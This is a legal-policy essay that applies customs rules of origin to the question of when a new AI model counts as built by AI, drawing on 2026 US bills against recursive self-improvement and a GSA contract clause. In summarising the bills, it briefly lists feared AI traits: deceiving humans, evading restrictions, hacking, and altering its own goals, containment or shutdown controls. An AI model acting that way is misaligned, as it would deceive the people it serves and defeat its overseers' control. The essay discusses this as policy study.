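# Trade rules of origin as a template for attributing AI contributions to models

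## What rules of origin decide, and the question about AI they might answer

Rules of origin are the legal tests customs officers use to assign a product to a country. Importers have to declare an origin for nearly everything they bring across a border, and the duty they pay often depends on it. The origin of a sack of coffee from one farm is obvious, but the origin of a machine with parts from six countries has to be decided by law because the machine wasn't made in any single place. In 2026, American legislators faced a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Several of them want to ban or license AI systems that improve themselves, which requires deciding when a new AI model counts as the work of AI rather than of people who used AI.

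Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes a bicycle from Chinese aluminium tubing, Japanese gears and Thai tyres. Vietnamese workers weld the frame, paint it and assemble the parts. The importing country has one rate of duty for Vietnamese bicycles and perhaps another for Chinese ones, but no rate for a bicycle that is 35 per cent Chinese. The customs officer therefore needs a rule for naming one country as the bicycle's origin. Most of the difficulty in this branch of law comes from having to choose a single country when several have contributed to different degrees.

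Different rules of origin serve different purposes. Preferential rules determine who gets a lower tariff. Countries that sign a trade agreement cut the duties on each other's goods, and without some test of origin anyone could claim the cut by sending goods through a member's port. *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion* (De Cooman, 2025) describes a subtler approach, in which firms keep their production where labour is cheap and move only the final stage to a country that enjoys the tariff cut. A preferential rule has to be strict enough to prevent this.

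Non-preferential rules cover the rest: "made in" marks, import quotas, anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports sold below their normal price), eligibility for government contracts, and trade statistics. The two sets of rules serve different purposes, so a bicycle can count as Vietnamese for the "made in" mark but not for the lower tariff. Trade lawyers accept this, because origin is a status that a product has for a particular purpose. An AI law could treat the question of who built a model the same way. The same model might count as AI-built under a reporting duty with a low threshold for AI contribution, and as human-built under a ban with a high one.

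Some goods raise no problem at all. Ore from a country's mines, crops from its fields and animals born and raised there are "wholly obtained" in that country, and nobody needs a further test. The counterpart in AI would be a model that people built with no help from AI systems, and at the leading companies there are probably none left. Everything else falls among goods made in several countries, where lawyers sort the inputs into originating ones (those that count as coming from the country or group in question) and non-originating ones, and then apply a test from one of a few families:

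- Under substantial transformation, the product comes from the last country where processing turned the inputs into a new article with a different name, character or use.
- Under a tariff shift rule, the product qualifies if it falls in a different class of the tariff schedule from its foreign inputs.
- Under a required-process rule, the product qualifies if a named operation, such as weaving the cloth, took place in the right country.
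- Under a value content rule, the product qualifies if a high enough percentage of its price or cost comes from the right place.

Export control law, which restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad, has two further tests. They determine whether the law applies to a product more than which country the product comes from. A de minimis threshold exempts a foreign-made product if its share of controlled content is small enough. A direct product rule applies to a foreign-made product if its maker used controlled technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains none of these.

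For AI, the inputs to classify are kinds of work. AI assistance here means work that AI systems do in the research and engineering that produces a new model: writing code, designing and running experiments, and reading the results. Two simple rules for classifying models would be useless. If any AI assistance made a model AI-built, a ban on AI-built models would cover every current frontier model, along with any small model whose programmer had accepted a suggestion from a coding tool. If any human participation made a model human-built, the ban would cover nothing, since a developer could always keep an employee on hand to approve the plan. Customs lawyers know the same two problems from trade, where almost no manufactured goods would count as domestic if one foreign screw disqualified them, and any product could qualify if one domestic screw were enough.

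### The 2026 bills on self-improving AI

The bills respond to worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Critics fear that this process will speed up while people drop out of it. Whether AI built a given model is at best a proxy for that, and does not directly determine how dangerous the model is, since a model built by people could be more dangerous than one built by AI. But a legislator who wants to stop or license the process has to identify individual models as instances of it.

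Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, would stop at once and could resume when the department had its staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled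 Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had a wider definition. It included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Both definitions depend on what a system can do, regardless of who or what built it.

The bill comes nearer to the question of origin in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The fullest account of that list comes from an opponent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, the bill lists six of them, and no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and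 development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. (Stan, working from a section-by-section summary, describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for. Reason's account quotes the text of the bill, so the stricter reading is the safer one.)

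Two of these traits bear on self-improvement, but neither is a test of origin. The capacity to automate research concerns what a system could build next, while a rule of origin concerns how the system was made. If a team of people, working without AI help, built a model that could automate AI research, the bill would ban it despite its entirely human origin. If AI agents designed a weather-forecasting model from start to finish, and the model had none of the six traits, the bill would ban the agents but not the model.

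The trait of modifying one's own functions is harder to define. A model that rewrites its own parameters while running would seem to have it. An agent that saves notes about its mistakes and works differently the next day might have it too, and many ordinary products do that. The wording fits worst when an agent writes the training code for a successor, because the successor is a different system. People who fear self-improvement mostly have this case in mind. A court could stretch "its own" to cover a line of models from one developer, but it would then need a way to decide when the old model's contribution to the new one was large enough to matter.

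Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. The same article cites a press release in which the sponsors claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the first trait already covers the systems that frontier companies run today. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is open to dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with most of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research, but a doubling may or may not count as "greatly". "Automate" is unqualified and could mean automating the whole research process or one task within it.

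Reason is hostile to the bill, but its complaint about definitions should trouble supporters too. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty." The criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer would want to know whether its next project fell within the bill's definitions.

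A narrower ban may follow. Early in November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. No text of a skinny bill seems to be public. It would depend more on the missing definition than the broad bill does, because it would not also ban superintelligence or pause large training runs.

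Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, relying on a CNBC report about a summary of the bill rather than the bill itself. The act would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that alter their basic goals, their containment or their shutdown controls "on their own". Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it.

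The phrase "on their own" comes closest in either proposal to a rule about mixed human and machine work. It implies that a change a person directs is acceptable and one a model makes unaided is not. The reported summary does not settle the cases in between, where most of the work now falls. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for ten ideas, let it test them all, and approve the winner after reading a page of results. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the model had improved itself on its own. Khanna's text may resolve this when he publishes it. A third measure, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal standards institute track self-improvement without banning it, according to Whitesides's House office, but the institute would still need to define what counts as self-improvement.

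### Rules of origin for artworks

The closest published use of the comparison is by Jerome De Cooman, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, who has written two papers applying rules of origin to pictures and texts that people make with generative AI. *When Art Becomes a Lemon* (2023) discusses law professor Nicolas Petit's proposal for labels of origin on such works, then considers the harder case in which a person and a machine both contributed. The second paper, from 2025, develops the idea using European customs law.

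De Cooman wants to solve what economists call a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a good used car is worth 10,000 dollars and a bad one 4,000, half the cars on sale are bad, and only the sellers know which. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about 7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers lower their offers, which in the extreme case stops trade altogether.

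De Cooman argues that a work's origin matters in art the way reliability matters in cars. His best example is the *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by a student of Leonardo da Vinci and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo, though the painting was no more beautiful than before. If buyers also value human-made works above machine-made ones but can't tell them apart, people who use AI have a reason to hide it, and honest human artists earn less for their work than they otherwise would.

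It is uncertain how much less buyers pay for AI art, because the evidence for a discount is thin. De Cooman cites an experiment in which viewers showed a bias against works attributed to AI, the doubtful copyright status of such works, and five auctions. The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, the first sale of its kind, sold for 432,000 dollars against a high estimate of 10,000. Of the next four works, three sold within or a little above their estimates and one found no buyer. Without the first sale, the decline mostly disappears. De Cooman concedes that five auctions cannot establish a trend, and he does not expect the art market to collapse. His case needs only the weaker claim that buyers care about origin and cannot observe it, which is plausible.

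De Cooman proposes a label but thinks that any use of AI would be a bad trigger for it. A painter who had used AI for a slight retouch would get the same label as someone who typed one sentence and sold the result. The label also would not reflect the effort a person puts into working with an AI tool. Jason Allen, who won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in the image generator Midjourney, went through around 900 versions. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI tools from its marking duty if they do not "substantially alter" what a user puts in, but De Cooman notes that the Act sets no threshold for substantial alteration.

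He borrows a test from customs law. In the EU, goods made in several countries originate where they underwent their last substantial, economically justified processing, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that this test can be expressed as a percentage of added value. Applied to art, the test requires the human contribution to be substantial relative to the machine's, so a human touch at the end does not make a work human-made. One way to measure the contribution is to compare the work before and after a person edited it. Sorting or assembling the machine's output would probably not be enough. Artists who expect a dispute should keep their prompts and intermediate images as proof.

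Some of this applies directly to AI models. An employee who signs off on what agents have built is like someone who adds a finishing touch to a picture, which isn't enough to make it human-made. But the question about models differs from De Cooman's in the harm caused by leaving it unanswered. Art buyers who cannot see origin pay the wrong price, and a truthful label fully solves that problem. The sponsors of the bills on self-improvement are worried about the process by which agents design models, rather than about customers overpaying for them, and a truthful label would not stop that process. The label would help only if it triggered a duty, such as a licence, an inspection or an order to stop. In that respect the AI question is closer than the art question to ordinary customs practice, where an importer cares where a bicycle comes from because a tariff depends on it.

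De Cooman asks whether the human share of a work is large enough to earn a label, whereas a regulator of self-improvement would ask whether the AI share of a model is large enough to cause concern. Both shares can be large in the same model, so a test that De Cooman's painter passes with a strong human contribution might be the wrong test for a laboratory where the AI contribution is also enormous.

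### The example model

No statute or published proposal appears to apply rules of origin to the making of AI models. This report therefore develops its own way of applying customs tests to models, using an invented case that doesn't match any real company's accounts.

A developer spends $1 billion on a new model, the example model. People set the project's goals and approve the budget, and AI agents running on the developer's previous model do much of the research. The developer spends the money as follows.

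| Item | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments that AI agents designed and launched | 300 |
| All other compute, including the final training run | 300 |
| Human researchers | 250 |
| Running the AI agents, at list price | 100 |
| Data and other costs | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Two of these lines look easy to classify. The 250 million for researchers buys human work and the 100 million for agents buys AI work, although the agent figure uses the list price an outside customer would pay, and running the agents may cost the developer much less. The first line is harder to classify because the chips that ran the experiments are neither human nor AI labour, people approved the spending, and agents decided what to spend it on. Whoever classifies that 300 million will largely decide the model's AI content, the share of the model that counts as the work of AI. The budget also covers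 only inputs and doesn't measure the capability gain, the improvement of the new model over the old one. An agent's cheapest idea may have produced most of that gain.

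## Substantial transformation: when inputs become a new article

Under substantial transformation, the main US test of origin, customs officers compare what went into a process with what came out, looking for a new name, character or use. If firms in several countries each made such a change, only the last one before import counts, however much the earlier work cost. Applying this test to the example model would therefore not require anyone to divide up its budget.

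The wording goes back to *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908), a dispute about corks. The brewer imported corks, cleaned and treated them so that they would seal beer bottles, and exported the bottled beer. It claimed a refund under a US law that returned the duty on imported materials a company used to manufacture goods for export. The Supreme Court refused the refund because the treated corks were still corks. It reasoned that many changes to a material fall short of manufacturing, which requires a new article to emerge with "a distinctive name, character or use", a phrase the Court took from an earlier case.

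*Substantial Transformation*, a paper by Peterson on the website of the US Court of International Trade, traces the phrase from the law on refunds to the law on country-of-origin marks. It entered marking law in a 1940 case about an American company that drilled holes in wooden blocks from Japan, added bristles and sold them as hairbrushes and toothbrushes. The appeals court held that the brushes didn't need a Japanese mark, because the marking law concerns the article on sale and the blocks had become part of a new article.

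In principle, a change in any one of name, character or use is enough for substantial transformation. In practice, a new name carries the least weight, partly because a trader could relabel the goods, and no recent decision has rested on a name change alone. Character means the essential structure, form, material or function that distinguishes an article. It is the vaguest criterion, and judges tend to treat it as part of use, which people in the trade can testify about. Some judges also consider how much value the process added, or whether it turned something manufacturers would buy into something consumers would buy.

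Judges have disagreed about whether assembly counts as substantial transformation. In *Energizer Battery v. United States* (2016), the Court of International Trade found that assembling a flashlight from finished parts did not, because assembly didn't alter the parts and each had a predetermined use in a flashlight. The same court later questioned this reasoning in a dispute involving Cyber Power Systems, which sells electrical equipment assembled in the Philippines. In 2020 it remarked that a finished flashlight does differ from "a pile of 50 unassembled constituent components". In 2022 it added that if a predetermined use ruled out transformation, no manufacturer could ever achieve one, since every part has some intended use. The company still didn't win at that stage, because although both sides agreed that assembly had given the goods a new name, the court wanted a trial on whether their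 character and use had changed.

The courts disagreed because they compared different things. The Energizer court compared each part before and after assembly, and a lens inside a flashlight is still a lens. The Cyber Power court compared the whole product with the unassembled parts.

Peterson mainly criticizes Customs and Border Protection, which issues rulings on origin. He argues that in dozens of rulings it cites the test and then decides on other grounds. Sometimes it assigns a product to the country that made the "essential" component, and sometimes to the country that supplied most of the parts. It also asks whether the processing was "sufficient" without defining how much is enough. In 2020, for example, it assigned a small desktop computer to the country that made its main circuit board. Court decisions are also hard to reconcile. One judge held that putting filler sheets into a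 binder makes a new article, a photo album, while another held that drawing rigid steel rod into flexible wire does not.

Peterson is a practising trade lawyer who picks examples to make a case, and he doesn't count how many rulings go wrong. But other countries have found the problem just as hard. Delegates to the World Customs Organization started work on common non-preferential rules in 1995, met in 18 formal sessions over about eight years, and failed to agree even on basic principles. Peterson would keep the American test, because a business that combines 50 components usually knows whether it has made a new product. He suggests that Customs write regulations for cases where intuition fails, such as a device that is fully assembled in one country but doesn't work until its software is loaded in another.

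### How Customs decides where software comes from

The courts first faced this problem in *Data General v. United States* (1982), when the Court of International Trade had to decide whether programming a blank memory chip made it a different article. The chip, called a PROM, could be programmed only once. The government argued that programming was a minor finishing step. The court held instead that it significantly changed the chip's character, pointing to the time, expense and expertise that went into developing the code pattern and the master chip from which the company made copies.

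The *Data General* court therefore gave weight to both the intellectual work behind the pattern and the moment when the pattern entered the chip. Later rulings on software separate the two. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler converts it into object code, which computers can run. By 2012, in ruling H192146, Customs was placing a program's origin where this conversion happened, even if programmers had written the source code elsewhere.

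These rulings mostly concern government purchasing. For purchases covered by the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, federal agencies may buy only products of the United States or designated countries. Before bidding, a software company with programmers elsewhere needs to know which country its product comes from.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (ruling H342822, 2025) applies the compiling rule to software written mostly abroad. Unifyia sells identity and credential management software to the federal government. Its American engineers designed the product. A team in India wrote 80 per cent of the source code, and Americans wrote the other 20 per cent. The American team then debugged the code, deleting or changing parts of it, and authorised its transfer to a US-based server or cloud service, which compiled it automatically.

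Customs found that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States. It reasoned that compiling had changed the character of the product from computer code to finished software, and its use from instructions to an executable program. The Indian team's 80 per cent share made no difference. The debugging didn't either, although the American staff had put real judgement into it. Customs cited three earlier rulings with the same outcome:

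| Ruling | Source code written in | Compiled in | Last substantial transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H243606 (2013) | China | United States | United States |
| H268858 (2016) | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| H301776 (2019) | United States and Canada | United States | United States |
| H342822 (2025) | India (80%), United States (20%) | United States | United States |

All four companies compiled their software in the United States, so Customs did not have to decide the origin of a program written entirely by Americans but compiled on a server in another country. Under its own reasoning, it would have to call that program foreign. In the Unifyia ruling, Customs held only that the software was not a foreign product, and told the company to ask the purchasing agency whether the software met the separate definition of a "U.S.-made end product".

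The compiling rule is clear, so a vendor can predict the result before starting work. It is also easy to exploit, because a company can employ programmers anywhere and choose the software's origin by choosing where to rent a server.

Customs has been stricter about software loaded onto finished hardware. In 2015 rulings on laptops, it held that loading software was not enough to make a new article. A laptop without its operating system is already recognisably a laptop, and copying a program onto a machine is a smaller step than writing one. The blank chip in *Data General*, by contrast, had no particular function until the company programmed it.

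### Who made the model?

Customs does not appear to have ruled on the origin of a trained AI model, so applying the test to models means extending the software cases. The training run is the closest equivalent to compiling. A developer starts with a program, data and a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. The program adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the network predicts the data well. The result has a new name, character and use, since it can hold a conversation and neither the training program nor the data can. Training is a more convincing transformation than compiling, which only translates instructions that programmers have already written.

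However, Customs determines where a product was made, while attributing an AI contribution requires identifying the person or AI agent responsible. In the Unifyia case, American staff authorised the build and American machines carried it out, so Customs had no reason to distinguish between them. In an AI laboratory, a cluster of chips carries out the training, but it is neither a person nor an AI agent, so the training has to be attributed to whoever launched the run.

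If an employee types the command that starts the example model's final training run, the model is human-made, even if agents wrote all the training code and designed all $300 million of experiments behind it. If an agent issues the same command, with the same budget, the model is AI-made, despite the $250 million spent on human researchers. A developer could therefore avoid a ban on AI-made models by having an employee type the command.

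Even the launch may be hard to identify. Large training runs last for weeks and crash along the way. A person might start the run on Monday, and an agent might restart it on Thursday from a saved copy, with a different mix of data and a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). A lawyer could call the restart either a repair or the last substantial step. It may also be unclear who launched a run if an agent schedules it for midnight and an employee approves the schedule that afternoon.

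The precedents can be read as giving the launch of a training run much less importance. The judge in *Data General* cared about the expertise behind the pattern, and Customs treated loading software onto a laptop as too minor to matter. Starting a run that someone else designed is closer to loading than to programming. On this reading, the decisive work is designing the training recipe, so agents that designed it made the model, no matter who types the command. This reading seems to fit legislators' fears better. But people and agents usually design the recipe together, so someone would have to weigh their contributions against each other, and substantial transformation was appealing because it avoided that comparison.

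### Changing a model after training

Developers rarely release a model straight from its main training run. Under the rule that the last transformation determines origin, a later step can replace the origin that the main run conferred. The most common later step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Some fine-tuning clearly changes what a model is for. A base model, which has only been through the main run, continues whatever text someone gives it, and fine-tuning can turn it into an assistant that answers questions. This resembles the change from a product that manufacturers buy to one that consumers buy, which judges use as a check. Fine-tuning the finished assistant to write in a bank's house style is more like treating corks, because the model is still an assistant afterward.

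Cases in between would be hard to predict. In one of Peterson's examples, a federal appeals court decided that converting panel vans into recreational vehicles was more than an alteration, largely because the vans had acquired a new name. A lawyer could make the same argument about a general assistant that a hospital fine-tunes and renames as a diagnostic tool. European regulators avoid some of these disputes by looking at how much computing power the modification used.

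Fine-tuning also gives developers a cheap way to change a model's origin. Suppose agents designed the example model and launched its main run, and two employees then spent 2 million dollars turning it into an assistant. If their work counts as a substantial transformation, work that took 0.2 per cent of the budget makes the model human-made. The EU requires the last processing to be economically justified, which would rule out a pointless extra step but not this one, since customers will pay far more for an assistant than for a base model.

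In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Whether the student is a new article depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the teacher's outputs, training has turned a collection of text into a working model, and the student's origin is whoever ran the training. If the input is the teacher itself, the student may have the same use as the teacher and might not be a new article. The first view fits customs practice better, because the teacher doesn't become part of the student, much as design tools don't count as content under export control rules. But under that view, a person could distil an AI-built model into one that counts as human-made and has much of the same ability, so the new label would do little to reassure someone worried about AI systems building better AI systems.

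A developer merges models by combining the parameters of two or more trained models with the same structure, often by averaging them, without a training run. This is close to assembly, so the result depends on whether a judge follows *Energizer* or *Cyber Power*. Under *Energizer*, the judge might see nothing new in the merged model, because its parents already did what language models do. A judge who preferred the *Cyber Power* reasoning would compare the merged model with its parents, and might find a new use if, for example, merging a model fluent in Japanese with one good at mathematics produced a model that could teach mathematics in Japanese.

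If merging doesn't create a new article, the merged model should keep its parents' origin, but this rule doesn't settle the matter when people built one parent and agents built the other. The shortcut that Peterson criticises would at least give an answer in that case, because Customs could assign the merged model the origin of the parent that supplied the "essential" ability. Developers and regulators would probably disagree about which ability that was.

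Compression is the easiest of these operations to classify. A developer stores each parameter with fewer digits, or removes parameters that contribute little, and gets a smaller model that does nearly the same things. In the closest precedent, the trade court found that orange juice made by diluting frozen concentrate was not a distinct product, because the concentrate hadn't changed enough. A compressed model should keep its origin for the same reason, even if it runs on a phone instead of in a data centre. But developers often retrain a compressed model to recover lost accuracy, and enough retraining would raise the same dispute as fine-tuning.

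### The "American AI" clause

The US government has already tried to write a rule of origin for AI systems, although the rule concerned countries, not the division of work between people and machines. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, circulated a draft contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", citing a memorandum from the White House budget office, but gave no test for a system that people in several countries had worked on. Another provision prohibited AI components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled.

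Unifyia's software shows why the missing test mattered. American staff compiled it, so a customs lawyer could say that the United States "produced" it. But the draft also required that the United States "developed" it, which is much harder to say because programmers in India wrote most of the code. The component ban was even stricter, since a Chinese model would still be a forbidden component even if an American company fine-tuned it so heavily that customs law would treat the result as a new American article.

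CGP's *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), from a coalition of government contractors, criticised both the definition and the ban on foreign components. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* noted that the ban extended to foreign open-source components of models. A later article from the same firm, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), recalled the criticism that the ban also covered open-source data and research. AI developers draw on papers, datasets and code from around the world, so a literal reading of the ban could have disqualified every system on the market.

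CGP also proposed sorting uses of AI into three tiers. Incidental use covers AI inside ordinary commercial tools, supporting use covers workflows that help with the contractor's product without driving it, and core use covers systems that directly produce the output or make decisions. CGP wanted the clause to apply only to core use. A law on AI-built models could borrow this distinction, ignoring an agent that tidies code but counting one that chooses the experiments. The law would then have to define what "driving" a research project means. In a laboratory where agents propose ideas and people choose among them, both could reasonably be said to have the core role.

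GSA published a revised draft for comment in June. The draft replaced the American-only rule with a duty to "maximize" the use of US-run models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the new criteria, described in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the company behind the model had to be incorporated in the United States and free from foreign compulsion, but incidental foreign components were acceptable. These criteria depended mainly on who ran the model. A contractor can prove where a company is incorporated with one document, which is far easier than proving where a model was developed.

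Objections continued after the revision, particularly over models that anyone can download. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership. But it called the "flowdown" duties, which require contractors to pass the clause's terms on to their suppliers, unworkable for developers of open-weight models (models with published parameters). A contractor who downloads a free model may never have dealt with its developer. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

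GSA issued the final text of the clause in memorandum RGO-2026-01 at the end of September. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use it immediately, before its effective date of 19 October and before any formal rulemaking. The clause still contains requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors need not pass these on to suppliers of open-source components or fully open models, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A fully open model is one whose architecture, parameters, code and training data the public can inspect. Will notes that a model whose developer publishes only the parameters doesn't qualify for this exception, so many popular open models remain subject to the rule.

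During the summer, Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, told GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA partly adopted this position. The final flowdown duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, a change that makes sense for a clause meant to protect that data. A law on self-improving AI couldn't do the same, because it would regulate authorship itself. The final clause also generally exempts AI tools that a contractor uses internally and doesn't deliver to the government. In an AI laboratory, that exemption would cover the agents that write the code and run the experiments for the next model.

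## Tariff shift and required processes: rules written stage by stage

Tariff shift rules let a customs officer decide origin by comparing code numbers, without judging whether a product is a new article. The codes come from the Harmonized System, which nearly all customs authorities use to classify goods. It sorts goods into two-digit chapters, four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings. Chapter 09 covers coffee, tea and spices; within it, heading 09.01 covers coffee, and subheading 0901.21 covers roasted coffee that has not been decaffeinated. A trade agreement can set a different rule for each of the more than 5,000 subheadings.

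The coffee rule in USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, reads "A change to heading 09.01 from any other chapter" in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. If a Canadian company roasts Colombian beans, the coffee doesn't qualify for the lower tariff, because green and roasted beans both belong to heading 09.01. Since hardly anything outside chapter 9 can become coffee, the rule in practice requires farmers to grow the beans in North America.

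Pepper gets easier treatment under the same agreement. Ground pepper qualifies after a change from any other subheading, and whole peppercorns have their own subheading, so a company can import peppercorns, grind them and claim the tariff cut. Grinding surely doesn't alter pepper more than roasting alters coffee. The rules differ because the negotiators required a change of chapter for coffee but only a change of subheading for pepper. US Customs reached the opposite result on coffee when it applied the substantial transformation test to government purchases. It decided that coffee originates in the country where it is roasted, as Gordon (2017) reported in *AdLaw By Request*.

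*Rules of Origin*, a World Customs Organization handbook from about 2012, describes tariff shift rules as simple and predictable because traders and customs officers already know the classification. It also says that some chapters of the classification take extensive knowledge to apply.

### Exclusions, minor operations and tolerances

Negotiators can adjust a tariff shift rule by excluding certain inputs, so that a change of class from those inputs doesn't count. Under USMCA, milk and cream qualify after a change from any other chapter, except from one tariff item in chapter 19 that covers food preparations rich in milk solids. Without the exception, a dairy could import such a preparation and turn it into milk products that count as local.

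Some agreements also require a particular input to be local. Fresh tomatoes are in chapter 7 and canned tomatoes in chapter 20, so canning always produces a tariff shift. *De Facto Convergence in Product Specific Rules of Origin* (Inama, 2025) found that USMCA lets canners use foreign tomatoes, while the European Union's agreements with Canada, South Korea and Japan require local ones. Under the EU agreements, origin therefore depends on where the tomatoes grew rather than on the change of chapter.

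Many agreements also list operations too minor to confer origin, such as washing, sorting, packing and labelling, even when they change a product's tariff classification. These lists often include "simple" assembly or mixing, and many agreements define a simple operation as one that needs neither special skills nor purpose-built equipment.

A tolerance works in the producer's favour by forgiving a small share of foreign inputs that fail to shift. Under USMCA these can make up 10 per cent of the product's price or total cost, up from 7 per cent under its predecessor NAFTA, according to National Law Review's *USMCA Rules of Origin* (2020). If a Canadian workshop sells a wooden bowl for $50, it can include up to $5 of foreign parts that already belong to the bowl's own heading. For textiles the agreement measures the 10 per cent by weight, as International Trade Administration's *Textile and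 Apparel Goods* (2023) shows. (Trade agreements call this tolerance "de minimis", a term that export control lawyers use for a separate test.)

### Rules that name a process

A process rule names an operation that has to happen in the right place. The EU-Japan agreement has one for titanium oxides, white pigments used in paint. According to Inama, a producer can qualify through a change of subheading, through a chemical reaction or one of a few other named processes, or by keeping foreign materials below a set share of the price. Agreements usually define a chemical reaction as a process that creates a molecule with a new structure by breaking bonds between atoms and forming new ones. Dissolving something in water doesn't count. A chemist can check whether a factory's process meets this definition, whatever the product's class.

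Clothing rules often cover a whole sequence of operations. ArentFox Schiff's *New Textile and Apparel Rules for the USMCA* describes the general "yarn-forward" rule, under which spinning the yarn and every later step must take place in North America. The fibre can come from anywhere. A shirt sewn in Mexico from American-woven cloth qualifies if an American mill spun the yarn from Indian cotton, but not if an Indian mill spun it. Sheng Lu Fashion's *USTR Factsheet* (2020) adds that USMCA extended local sourcing to some smaller parts of a garment, such as pocket fabric. Exceptions let makers of certain products use foreign fabric if they cut and sew it locally.

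Negotiators often write yarn-forward as a tariff shift rule with a long list of exclusions. A shirt, for example, must change tariff chapter, but a change from the yarn or fabric chapters does not count. Inama distinguishes a rule's form (how negotiators drafted it) from its substance (the manufacturing it requires). By that distinction, a shift rule with enough exclusions is a process rule in substance.

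### A schedule of classes for AI development

No official schedule divides AI development into classes, so applying a tariff shift rule to models requires inventing one. An illustrative schedule might have seven classes and use the common term "weights" for a model's parameters.

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | Web pages, books, recordings |
| 2. Training data | Text and images that someone has filtered, labelled or generated for training |
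| 3. Code | The programs that prepare data and run the training |
| 4. Training recipe | The network's design, the mix of data, the length of the run and other settings |
| 5. Base weights | The parameters after the main training run |
| 6. Post-trained weights | The parameters after fine-tuning and other later training |
| 7. Deployed system | The weights together with tools, filters and instructions for customers |

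If human work counts as originating and AI work as non-originating, with people treated as the home country, the simplest rule for a new model would be "a change to base weights from any other class", carried out by people. If agents wrote all the code for the example model and devised its recipe, and an employee launched the main run, the model would count as human-made, because the code and recipe belong to classes 3 and 4 and the resulting weights belong to class 5. The same would be true of any model whose training a person launched, because training always turns data and code into weights. The rule therefore can't separate models that agents designed from models that people designed, and origin depends on who started the run, as it did under substantial transformation.

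A plain shift rule does better on changes to a finished model. If a hospital fine-tunes a general assistant into a diagnostic tool, the weights belong to class 6 before and after, so the tool keeps the assistant's origin and nobody has to argue about its name or use. Compressing a model or merging two assistants would produce no shift either. But the last shift in the schedule is too easy to make. An employee who puts an agent-built model behind a website moves it from class 6 to class 7, so the schedule would need a list of minor operations that don't confer origin, including deployment. Restarting a crashed run and converting a file to another format would also belong on the list. Launching a run that someone else designed probably would too, and then the plain rule would have no operation left to count for base weights.

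A legislator would have to add exclusions to separate one model from another. A rule might accept a change to base weights "from any other class, except from a training recipe that AI agents devised". People would then have to devise the training recipe for a model to count as human-made. A further exclusion for code would require people to write the programs, and one for training data would rule out text that AI systems generated. Together, the exclusions would form a list of jobs that AI agents may not do. The difficult choices are all about which stages to exclude, and the classes do little more than name those stages.

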